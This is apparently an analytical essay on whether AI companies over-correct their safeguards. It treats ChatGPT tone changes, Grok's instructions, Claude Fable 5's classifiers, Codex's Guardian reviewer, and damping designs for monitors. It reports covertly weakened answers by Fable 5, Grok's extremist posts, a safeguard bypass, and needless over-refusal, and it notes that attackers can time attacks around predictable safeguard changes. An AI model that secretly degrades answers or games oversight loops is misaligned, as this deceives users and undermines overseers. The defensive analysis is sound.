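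The shift from too flattering to too cold, and then part of the way back, may not have been a single swing, because GPT-5 was a new model and its tone need not have come from the measures against flattery. Some of the disappointment was also unrelated to tone. Altman wrote that the program that chooses between versions of the model had broken on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users also complained of slower, shorter answers and tighter limits on use, and some suspected cost-cutting, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). Shorter answers can feel colder even when they are just as flattering.

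Different users also wanted different things. The warmer version met its own backlash. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that answers had started to include "Great question!" OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had already conceded that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. A company that responds to whichever group is complaining will keep changing direction because its set point keeps moving, which would look like hunting from outside even if each change worked as intended.

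OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy after the change. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. Users had complained about a lack of warmth, but the announcement gave no measure of warmth before or after the change, so it is unclear from the record whether GPT-5 had overshot.

### Mental-health conversations

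On 10 August 2025, while users were still complaining that GPT-5 was cold, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should not reinforce delusions in mentally fragile people. He thought only a small percentage of users could not keep reality and fiction apart. By October, OpenAI had deliberately restricted models such as GPT-5 for several weeks to reduce the risk to such people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT respond more like a real person*.

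Altman announced on 14 October that OpenAI would relax the restrictions "in most cases". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes in full the passage in which he wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He explained that OpenAI had accepted this because the problem was serious, and that it now had better tools.

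Altman's account of deliberate caution followed by relaxation may well be true, but he gave it on the day he announced the relaxation, which makes it weaker evidence than a plan published in advance. The announcement also included a change of aim that has little to do with whether the earlier restrictions had overshot. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults from about December, under a principle of treating adults like adults.

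OpenAI also had commercial reasons to loosen its restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) linked the move to users' complaints that the chatbot had lost some of its charm. Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025) noted that competitors, including Elon Musk's xAI, already offered more sexually explicit chatbots.

Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company, with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, had cut the responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. This supports Altman's claim that the tools had improved. But he had said the restrictions made ChatGPT worse for users without mental health problems, and the figure does not measure how often it had been needlessly restrictive with them,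 so this case is undecided too.

### Grok's instructions

xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, several times in 2025. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and undid it. That was the repair of a fault, with no earlier correction that could have gone too far.

Grok's behavior in July is a better candidate for over-correction. xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction. The company later blamed outdated code, active for about 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. If the new instruction was responsible, xAI's attempt to make Grok less cautious went far past its aim. But if the old code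 was responsible, xAI removed an instruction that may have done little harm. The order of events suggests overshoot, but confirming it would require comparing Grok's answers to the same questions under each set of instructions.

### Claude Fable 5

The fullest record concerns Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* screen each conversation for requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards to selected organisations under the name Mythos 5.

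| Date in 2026 | Change to the safeguards | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with broad limits on cybersecurity and most biology | Safeguards act in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Stops one reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding requests |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
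| Start of September | Fable 5.1, which users may ask to find software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The November figures come from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the rest come from Anthropic's announcements.

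The biology safeguards were not a response to an incident, although the 85 per cent figure alone makes them look like a dramatic over-correction. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that they were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it meant to reduce the false positives, meaning harmless requests that a classifier flags. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's Dianne Penn predicting the same reduction on launch day. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, so the company blocked almost all biology questions to release the model for everything else.

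If the August and November cuts can be multiplied together, about 9 per cent of the original biology blocks remain. This is planned caution rather than overshoot, because both changes went in the same direction, as when an engine approaches its set point slowly from one side.

Commercial pressure may have sped up the loosening, although Anthropic had already announced in June that it was moving in that direction. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

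### A correction that Anthropic thought unnecessary

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the more complicated history of the cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

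The suspension lasted 19 days and affected far more people than the order required. However, the excess came from a crude actuator, because Anthropic could only switch the models off for everyone at once. The stop was also latched, since access could return only when the government lifted the order.

Meanwhile, Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a margin of safety. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and admitted that this would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

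Two months later Anthropic let people use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, though not to build attacks from them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* partly attributes the 60 per cent drop in interventions to this change. So the company tightened its safeguards on work it considered low-risk, and then permitted much of it.

This is the strongest sign of overshoot among the 2026 cases, because the new classifier was known to produce false positives for legitimate users and a later change loosened the restrictions. It still does not meet the test. Anthropic did not publish the false positive rate before or after 1 July, and it had promised in the same announcement to reduce false positives, so the relaxation was again planned. It is also unclear whose aim the July correction served. It went too far by Anthropic's own view of the danger, but it may have been proportionate if the aim was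 to convince the government that the bypass no longer worked.

Anthropic reversed a policy much faster in the week of the launch. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing AI, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that the company estimated this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and critics objected strongly to the secrecy. By 11 June, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic had apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that such requests would visibly fall back to another model.

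In this case, Anthropic made the safeguards visible but did not loosen them. It explained in its statement that hidden safeguards can be aimed narrowly, with very few false positives, while visible ones have to withstand people who probe them. The visible safeguards could therefore block more harmless requests than the hidden ones did, so Anthropic's quick apology and reversal do not show that the original correction was too strong.

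### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also switches to a weaker model when a classifier detects suspicious activity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, by the blogger Vaughan (2026), reports that after repeated flags Codex can do this for a user's whole account until the user gains approval or the restriction expires. Vaughan found dozens of complaints that this had happened to people doing legitimate work. The complaints show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the classifier handled correctly.

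In February 2026, a user in the forum thread *Ask HN* (2026) posted a log in which the older GPT-5.2 had answered in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. A commenter in another thread, started by usefulposter, attributed such cases to a bug that OpenAI appeared to have fixed. This is weak evidence, but if the commenter is right, OpenAI repaired a malfunction rather than a setting that someone had made too strong.

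The update of 9 July fits the idea of overshoot better. OpenAI rewrote the instructions of Guardian, an automatic reviewer that checks what Codex is about to do, so that it would catch more dangerous operations. Vaughan (2026) reports that Guardian then treated ordinary code uploads to a programmer's own private store as data theft, which is well past any sensible aim. But he calls the false-positive rate "catastrophic" without giving a figure. Judging whether OpenAI over-corrected would require the rates before and after the update, and a dated reversal that OpenAI made because of them.

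He also describes a fault that could not be fixed by making the classifier stricter or more lenient. The classifier gave similar scores to a request to fix a security check in "my" program and a request to bypass one in "their" program, because it reacted to which words appeared together and ignored who owned the code. With a sensor like that, a company can either block both requests or allow both. It may alternate between the two as complaints and incidents arrive, without ever finding a setting that works.

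### What companies would have to publish

Most of the published figures are percentage cuts in the number of blocks, which could come from either a better safeguard or a weaker one. Suppose 10,000 requests about cybersecurity arrive in a day and 100 are harmful.

| | Old safeguard | More accurate classifier | Same classifier, set more loosely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 98 | 98 | 70 |
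| Harmless requests blocked | 902 | 302 | 330 |
| All blocks | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful requests missed | 2 | 2 | 30 |

Both new safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer blocks, but one of them misses fifteen times as many harmful requests as before. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which would put Fable 5.2 in the middle column. Outsiders would need the number of missed harmful requests to check this.

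The figures are also hard to combine into a series. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same improvement as 60 per cent fewer false positives in one place and 60 per cent fewer interventions in another. These would be equal only if correct interventions had also fallen by 60 per cent, or if there had been hardly any. The rules had also changed, so the new safeguard was right to allow searches for vulnerabilities that the old one had been right to block.

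To show whether a correction overshot, a company would have to keep a fixed set of harmless and harmful requests and run it on every version of a safeguard, including the one in use before the incident. It would publish the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of harmful ones missed, and record changes to the rules separately from changes to the classifier. Before each correction, it would also have to state its target rates and whether it expected to relax them. For a chatbot's tone, reviewers could score answers to the same questions for flattery and for warmth, with separate results for groups of users who want different things.

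The measurements would have to be frequent. The sycophantic GPT-4o was in use for less than a week, so a monthly measurement could have missed it.

Companies may not want to reveal how many harmful requests get through, since attackers could use the information. They could give those numbers to government testers and publish the rest. Outsiders could also collect some of the evidence themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. If these organisations sent the same prompts to each new version and counted the refusals and fallbacks, they could track how strict the safeguards were without relying on Anthropic.

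## What would damping look like in AI oversight?

A company that found a safeguard swinging between too strict and too loose could adapt the engine builders' remedies. The table pairs each remedy with a counterpart in AI oversight that serves the same function.

| On the engine | What it does | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Oil in a dashpot | Resists fast movement and vanishes at rest | A limit on how fast a safeguard may change, or a correction that eases off as the error shrinks |
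| Droop | Lets the correction stop at a small lasting error | A tolerated band, with stronger responses further outside it |
| Heavier flywheel | Slows the system, so the correction has time to act | Staged release, or a delay before an agent's actions take effect |
| Freer joints | Let small corrections start early | Small, prompt changes in place of long inaction and one large change |
| Ignoring changes within a stroke | Prevents responses to errors that reverse by themselves | Averaging readings over a suitable period |

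Staged release limits the harm a fault can do before the company notices it. Suppose a fault in a new model causes 1,000 harmful actions a day once everyone can use it, and the company needs two days to notice. Releasing the model to everyone at once allows 2,000 harmful actions, while releasing it to 1 per cent of users allows about 20. Delaying an agent's actions has a similar effect. If its payments go through after ten minutes and the monitor takes two minutes to check each one, the monitor can cancel a bad payment instead of reporting it afterwards.

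A procedure that makes a small change as hard to approve as a large one would act like static friction. Staff would leave a slightly loose safeguard alone until an incident forced them to act, and would then probably change it a lot. Letting the engineers who run the safeguard make small changes without approval would reduce this friction.

Averaging requires choosing a period. If people make more risky requests at weekends, a daily reading rises and falls every week although the safeguard has not changed. A seven-day average removes this cycle, but the readings in it are three days old on average, which adds three days of lag. A 30-day average adds about two weeks of lag and does not completely remove the cycle, because 30 is not a multiple of seven.

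*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI that coordinates clinical care, uses a cumulative sum to detect lasting changes. In the simplest version of this method, a program adds up how far each reading exceeds the usual level plus an allowance, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 1 point and a limit of 5, a single reading 4 points above the usual level adds only 3 to the total. Daily readings 3 points above it add 2 each and raise the alarm on the third day. *ClinGuard* also resets the usual level whenever the AI model changes, because the old readings may no longer be a fair comparison.

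### Waiting for a correction to show

Suppose a company wants a safeguard to let through 10 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test, because a stricter setting would block too much legitimate work. The safeguard has been letting through 18 per cent, an error of 8 points. The company can change the setting every week, but each test result is a week old. Each change is sized to remove nine-tenths of the error in the latest result.

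The first change cuts the error to 0.8 points. But the next result still reflects the old setting, so the company removes another 7.2 points and ends up 6.4 points too strict. The table shows the errors, in percentage points, under this policy and four alternatives.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 0.9 of the last reading every week | 8 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −7.1 | −1.4 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
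| Remove 0.9 every second week | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove 0.25 every week | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Remove 0.9 every week, but at most 2 points | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| The same, but ignore readings within 2 points of the target | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting every second week works best. The company's corrections are just as strong, but it makes each one only after the effect of the last has appeared in the results. If the results were three weeks old, it would have to wait four weeks between changes.

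The small weekly corrections also settle without hunting, but they leave the safeguard too loose for longer. From week 1 to week 7, the errors above target add up to 15.7 for the small corrections, 13.8 for the hunting loop and 1.8 for the fortnightly one. On this measure, making every correction smaller is worse than letting the loop hunt, though the hunting loop also blocks too much legitimate work for three weeks.

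A company could avoid the wait by keeping track of corrections whose effects have not yet appeared. In week 1 it would take the old reading of 8, subtract the 7.2 points it had just removed, and correct nine-tenths of the remaining 0.8. The errors would then run 8, 0.8, 0.08. This works only if the company knows how strongly the safeguard responds. Waiting is safer if the company misjudges that response. If each change were twice as strong as expected, the errors with fortnightly corrections would run 8, −6.4, −6.4, 5.1, and the swings would still shrink.

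The cap of 2 points keeps the overshoot small, but it doesn't damp the loop. Oil in a dashpot resists slow movements as well as fast ones, whereas the cap has no effect once the errors are small enough. The loop then makes strong corrections from old evidence again, and the error swings back to 1.6 points above target by week 9.

Ignoring small errors stops these remaining swings. In the table the error ends at zero, but from other starting points it can stop anywhere within the band. The safeguard may then stay slightly too loose or too strict, just as an engine with droop runs slightly fast or slow.

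The band also has to be wider than the random variation in the test. With 400 harmful requests and a true rate of 10 per cent, roughly one result in six would differ from that rate by more than 2 percentage points by chance. With 1,600 requests, fewer than one in a hundred would. A company that wants a narrow band therefore needs larger tests.

### Thresholds, caps and cooldowns

Several designs published in 2026 include devices of this kind, mostly to keep AI agents reliable rather than specifically to make them safe. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a monitor that combines 20 signals from a group of agents into a score between 0 and 100. When the score falls to 85, the monitor checks the agents more often, and it returns to normal only when the score reaches 88. Below 70, it takes preventive steps, such as reducing low-priority work, and relaxes them at 73. Below 50, it shuts the agents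 down in an orderly way, and a person has to confirm the restart.

This is hysteresis with graded responses, ending in a latched stop. The monitor also estimates when the score will reach 50 from how fast it is falling, so it can act early, as an inertia governor did. A score of 60 falling by 5 points an hour would reach 50 in two hours. Liu suggests that people can investigate if 30 minutes remain, but that the system should stop by itself if only two minutes remain.

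The system ran in production for 15 days, with six sets of agents. Its main results are about how accurate its forecasts were, not whether the separate thresholds reduced switching. Scores ranged from 53.8 to 93.0, so none reached the level for the final stop.

Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, use more of the engine remedies at once. Their system, developed at Ericsson, adjusts the service targets of a mobile phone network when conditions make them unreachable. An alert starts when the share of recent readings that miss the target rises above one level, and ends when it falls below a lower one. During an alert, a small language model decides only whether to raise the target, lower it or leave it alone. A fixed rule sets the size of the change:

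change = *g* × (gap − *d*)

The gap is the distance between the target and the average reading, *d* is the tolerated gap, and *g* is the gain. If the gap is smaller than *d*, the target does not change. With a target of 7 megabits per second, an average of 6, a *d* of 0.2 and a *g* of 0.5, the target falls by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 megabits per second.

Under this rule, the correction starts from zero at the edge of the tolerated band and grows with the error beyond that edge. This avoids the jump caused by Porter's sticking joints, which also hold a correction back until the error is large enough, but then release all the accumulated force at once.

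The Ericsson design also caps the size of each change, limits the number of changes in one alert and imposes a *cooldown*, a minimum time between changes. Demirel and colleagues tested the whole system in a simulator of a 5G network, where total throughput rose by 4.79 per cent once the adjustments began. That figure doesn't measure what the caps and cooldowns contributed. Demirel and colleagues also note that the limits on abrupt changes can leave a target out of reach for a while after conditions worsen.

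Some cooldowns do not steady a loop. *REGAL* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with company data, combines hysteresis with a cooldown on repeated alerts about the same problem. This reduces the number of messages staff receive, but it gives the last correction more time to work only if people change something each time an alert arrives.

The most thoroughly tested of these designs manages traffic to an AI service. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to stop groups of coding agents from failing when they all call the same service at once. The program halves its limit on simultaneous requests after an error or a long delay, and otherwise raises the limit by half a request at a time. If at least half of the recent requests fail, it blocks all requests for 10 seconds and then lets one through as a test. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes.

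In tests against an imitation AI service, 72 to 100 per cent of the agents failed without the program whenever ten or more worked at once. With it, 0 to 18 per cent failed. But when the researchers switched off parts of the program, they found that automatic retries mattered most. With only the limit on simultaneous requests, 82 per cent of the agents still failed.

A safeguard built on the same rules would keep swinging by design. If trouble starts at ten simultaneous requests, the program cuts the number to five, takes ten steps to climb back and then cuts it again. It averages about 7.5 requests and spends most of its time below the limit, which may be a sensible trade when overload is much worse than idle capacity. The probe is harder to adapt to AI oversight. If 40 per cent of requests were still failing, a single probe would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and it would reveal almost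 nothing about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, warned in October that hysteresis can also be too strong. In one of the book's examples, an agent mistakes a surge of visitors for an attack and blocks them. Another agent sees less traffic and shuts down servers, and the first then lets the visitors back onto the servers that remain. To prevent such cycles, an agent may reverse a decision only if the reversal improves the result by at least a fraction *h*. For one kind of supervising program, control theory gives the average time between switches as

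ln(1 + *h*) / (2λ*m*)

where *m* is the number of arrangements to choose from and λ is the rate at which the program discounts old results. With eight arrangements, a λ of 0.0005 per second and an *h* of 10 per cent, this comes to about 12 seconds. Stretching it to five minutes would take an *h* of about 1,000 per cent, so the agent would hardly ever change its mind.

The delay before a correction also has a limit. In a simple model, an error dies away only if the strength of the correction times the delay is less than π/2. If the correction removes the error at a net rate of a tenth per minute, the response has to arrive within about 16 minutes. Goujon therefore wants hysteresis strong enough to space out the switches but prompt enough to stay within this limit. The book is conceptual and contains no measurements, and Goujon acknowledges that nothing shows AI agents meet the assumptions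 behind the formulas.

The earlier example of the restricted files shows the same trade-off. With a single threshold of 10 attempts a day and reports two days old, the number of attempts swung between 6 and 12 in a nine-day cycle. If the restriction ended only when the reported number fell below 7, the number would swing between 3 and 12 in a cycle of about 13 or 14 days. The restriction would switch less often, but the swings would be wider because the reports would still be two days old. Separate thresholds therefore work poorly when the problem is old evidence, although they work well for random variation around a limit.

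### A wait between models

The longest cooldown under discussion is a wait between generations of AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law on the most advanced AI that would include speed limits on self-improvement. According to Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, under the proposal a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research.

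Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment and could lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the delay, the company will keep each new frontier model out of research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The commitment as worded covers only this use.

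Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and so weakens the effect of each round of fission on the next. The wait can also be compared to a governor, though Amodei doesn't do so. In that comparison, it resembles the pause between fortnightly corrections, because it gives a company time to learn what its last change did before making another.

The wait helps the loop only if the evaluation finishes before the wait ends. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes 45 days. A 60-day wait leaves 15 days to decide how to respond to the results. With a 14-day wait, the model would already have been helping to build its successor for a month when the results arrived. If the company could finish the same evaluation in ten days, a 14-day wait would be enough, and extending it to 90 days would not help this particular loop any further.

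The results must also be able to change the decision, or the wait only adds delay. Someone needs the authority to retrain the model, restrict it or extend the wait. Even then, the evaluation can miss problems. One of the Claude incidents disclosed in 2026 took about seven months to be discovered, more than twice the longest wait under discussion.

The critics judge the wait mainly by how much time it would gain. Gould and Bostock tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Häggström, who wants companies to stop rather than slow down, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more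 generations would be needed, so the waits would total 84 days.

These calculations bear on Amodei's aim of gaining time to prevent risks, but they don't settle whether a wait would steady the loop. A wait of any length would need fast, reliable tests to do that, and with them a short one could be enough. Continuing research during the wait would also affect the feedback. *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* describes pausing the AI itself after each round, so that nothing changes during the tests. Under Amodei's proposal, the older model would keep working on its successor, so some decisions about the successor would still be made before the test results were available.

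The post also mentions that developers could speed up their tests if they could not slow the improvement. It would make sense for the loop to combine a minimum wait with a rule that keeps the new model out of the research until its evaluation is complete. The wait would then lengthen automatically if models became harder to test. Its length would be less predictable, though, and a company under commercial pressure might shorten it by making the evaluation easier to finish.

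### Emergencies

Damping can delay the response to a real emergency. In the safeguard example, the 2-point cap leaves the error at 6 points after one week and 4 after two, which is too slow if one of the extra requests could lead to irreversible harm.

An attacker can also plan around a predictable loop. Someone who knows that a safeguard changes only every second Monday can start an attack just after a change. If the loop allows a fixed number of changes in one alert, the attacker can use them up by provoking minor ones. A company can vary the dates and keep the limits secret, but a patient attacker may work them out from the safeguard's behaviour.

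The best design would use two separate mechanisms: a latched stop, with no averaging or cooldown, for signs of severe harm, and a damped loop for routine adjustments. Chemical plants have long worked in a similar way. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents as plant operators, uses alarms with hysteresis as a first warning. If the condition worsens, an interlock (a device that automatically prevents a dangerous operation) acts, and finally the whole plant stops.

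*ClinGuard* responds at different speeds to different types of evidence. It evaluates a single event, such as a failed delivery or a missing acknowledgement, as soon as it happens. The design target is to respond within seconds by reducing the AI's freedom to act, but this speed is not a measured result. It judges trends across many patients over longer periods. Either kind of evidence can lead to tighter limits, but only a single event can stop an action already under way.

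Goujon lets one person impose a new restriction on AI agents with immediate effect, while a new permission needs two signatures and has to wait until the system has had time to settle. The book justifies this difference by arguing that refusing an action "creates no new security risk". That is often true of security in the narrow sense, but a refusal can still do harm. An agent that stops halfway through arranging a patient's treatment may leave the patient untreated.

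Fast stops also produce false alarms, which can waste more effort than one might expect. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated when interrupting a robot that seems to be failing and starting again saves effort. With one robot-control model, 13.7 per cent of runs failed, and the alarm caught 88 per cent of the failures. Even so, stopping saved effort only if the alarm interrupted no more than 1.01 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. In 1,000 runs, that is about 121 correct alarms and no more than nine false ones. With the other model, the limit was 0.45 per cent. The actual false-alarm rate was well above the limit for both models.

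The limit is so low because resetting the robot takes ten times as long as a normal run. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the rest of that run, while a false alarm adds an unnecessary reset.

Severe harm changes this calculation, but false alarms are still a large burden when the harm is rare. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten would be seriously harmful. A detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. It causes about 1,000 needless stops a day, or 111 for every harmful action it prevents. If each stop takes a person ten minutes to review and release, the company needs about 21 full-time reviewers. Automatic stops are still worthwhile if preventing one harmful action outweighs 111 needless interruptions and the cost of the reviews. That seems likely for a cyberattack on a hospital but much less likely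 for a rude email.

The company could require two detectors to flag an action before stopping the service. If each were as good as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, needless stops would fall from 1,000 a day to about one, but the pair would catch only about eight of the ten harmful actions. The reduction would probably be smaller, since two detectors built on similar AI models would likely make many of the same mistakes. The company could also limit disruption by stopping a single action or agent instead of the whole service, provided the harm cannot spread from one agent to others.

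The two systems also need to keep their evidence separate. Otherwise a routine loop could make the same mistake as the manager in the restricted-files example, counting the quiet days under a stop as good news and loosening other safeguards just before someone lifted the stop. Alarms can lead to the opposite mistake. *OperAItor* points out that one equipment fault may set off several alarms at once. If a routine loop made a separate correction for each of three alarms, a cautious gain of 0.3 would become 0.9, and with week-old evidence the safeguard would start to swing again.
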